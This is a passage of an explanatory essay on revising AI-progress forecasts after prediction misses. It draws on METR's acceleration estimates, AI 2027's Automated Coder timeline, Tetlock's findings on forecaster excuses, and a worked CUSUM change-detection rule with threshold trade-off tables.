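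METR's findings were new, so they don't show that the August medians were unreasonable, but the added confidence is harder to defend. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had moved the group's dates for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The August forecasts still relied on a version of that model. The three methods that agreed all used it, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in how it treated the speed-up.

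The November evidence is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true rate were near the bottom of that range, the August model's error would be much smaller. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration, in which case automation would explain less of it.

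### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on world politics for forecasts and later asked them to explain the results. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how those who were wrong defended their beliefs. Many remained almost as confident in their underlying views as before. Some argued that they had almost been right. For example, experts who had expected the Communist Party to stay in power in the Soviet Union tended to believe that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others argued that they were wrong only about the timing and that the event would still happen.

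Either claim can be true. The direction of the 2022 MATH error, for example, depended on a single day. But people rarely describe their successes as almost wrong, and a forecaster who discounts a near miss should discount a narrow success by as much. Forecasters who give probabilities don't need the defence, because someone who gave the actual outcome a 40% chance already scores better than someone who gave it 5%.

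A forecaster can fairly claim that only the timing was off once they give a new date. AI Futures Project did this by rescaling *AI 2027* to the measured pace of progress, which was 75% of the scenario's pace. That puts Automated Coder in mid-2027. If Automated Coder hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, progress will have been less than half as fast as in the scenario, and nobody could still call the scenario roughly on track on coding automation.

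Todd suggests a similar correction for AI company leaders, whose six-month predictions would have done well if people had read them as predictions for the next six to 18 months. An observer can test this correction by waiting 18 months. But the range is generous, since a prediction counts as correct whether it comes true on time or takes three times as long.

### Changing the interval but not the median

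Two forecasters can both keep the same median and still disagree about whether anything has changed. In August, Kokotajlo narrowed the model's distribution slightly because the methods agreed. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

When misses are larger than expected but fall on both sides, the forecaster should widen the interval and leave the median unchanged. Suppose the yearly excesses in the worked series had been +0.7, −0.6, +0.5 and −0.6. They average zero, so they give no reason to change the growth rate. But their typical size is 0.6 doublings, twice the assumed standard deviation of 0.3, and errors this large would occur only about 0.3% of the time if that assumption were right. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the interval for a four-year forecast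 of 4 doublings would run from 1.6 to 6.4 instead of 2.8 to 5.2. Four errors give only a rough estimate of spread, so the forecaster might widen the interval by less than this. The Metaculus tournament forecasts needed this kind of correction because they were unbiased overall but overconfident.

Errors that all fall on one side usually call for changing the median as well as widening the spread. The exception is a miss with two plausible causes that have opposite implications for future growth. Unexpectedly high capex this year might mean that growth has sped up, or that companies paid suppliers early and will spend less next year. If a forecaster thinks next year's growth is equally likely to be 0.3 doublings above the old projection or 0.3 below it, the median stays the same, but the standard deviation of the one-year forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.42 doublings.

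The interval around a forecast date can also widen because the event now seems further away. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog asked whether a year of new data should reduce uncertainty about when the Automated Coder milestone will arrive. The project replied that it should on average, but that its forecasters might become less certain if the milestone came to seem later, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years and compute should grow more slowly in those years.

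### A rule fixed in advance

A forecaster can avoid inventing reasons after a miss by deciding beforehand how much evidence will trigger a revision. The statistician E. S. Page proposed such a rule in 1954, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories use to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. Divide each year's excess growth by its standard deviation to get z. The running total C starts at zero, and each year

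new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + z − k)

The rule subtracts the allowance k every year so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a negative total only means that recent data look normal, so the rule resets it to zero. The best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect. In the worked series, growth of 1.3 doublings instead of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation, so k should be 0.5 to detect it.

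| Year | Excess growth | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | +0.4 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The forecaster revises the growth rate when C passes a threshold. C passes a threshold of 2 in year 4, but it wouldn't pass a threshold of 4 until year 7 if growth continued at 1.325. Until C passes the chosen threshold, the forecaster keeps the old growth rate but still starts each forecast from the latest outcome.

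Because k is half the target shift, e^C is a likelihood ratio here. With C at 2.33, the ratio is about 10, the same as the one calculated earlier from these four years for growth of 1.3 against growth of 1. A threshold of 2 requires a ratio of about 7, and a threshold of 4 requires about 55.

The rule works only on errors that don't overlap. If the forecaster used the accumulated errors of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 instead, C would reach 4.2 in year 3 and trigger even the higher threshold.

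A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. For normally distributed shocks, a standard approximation gives these averages for a forecaster who watches only for faster growth:

| Threshold | Years until a false alarm | Years to detect growth of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

Watching for slower growth as well as faster growth roughly halves the time until a false alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives that time as 465 observations for a two-sided chart with a threshold of 5.

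According to the software maker SigmaXL, users typically set the threshold at 4 or 5. That suits a factory that measures its output every hour, but a forecaster with one observation a year would wait eight to ten years for a signal. SigmaXL also mentions a larger allowance of 0.9 for people who want to ignore small shifts. With that allowance, C in the worked series would be only 0.87 after four years.

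The software company SAS lists economic cost as one basis for choosing the settings. Suppose the growth rate changes about once every ten years. Between changes, a threshold of 2 will produce about 0.26 false alarms, compared with 0.08 for a threshold of 3, but the lower threshold will detect the change about two years sooner. Using 3 instead of 2 is worthwhile only if a false alarm does more than about 11 times as much harm as a year of delay. For using 4 instead of 3, the ratio must be above 36. If the growth rate changes once a century, those ratios fall to about 1.1 and 3.6, because there is much more time for false alarms between changes.

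A company that would build an unneeded data centre after a false alarm might reasonably choose a threshold of 3 or 4. Someone preparing safety measures for more capable AI, who loses little by preparing early, should choose 2 or less. The same person can use a higher threshold for signs of slower growth, because a false alarm there would mean relaxing too soon. If revising has almost no downside, the forecaster doesn't need a threshold, and the small yearly updates of a Kalman filter will work better.

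Anthropic's safety policy already contains a similar threshold, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate of the speedup is almost exactly two, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, so whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on how sure the company has to be. A forecaster should also set the required level of confidence in advance, for example by revising once the probability of having passed the threshold reaches 50%.
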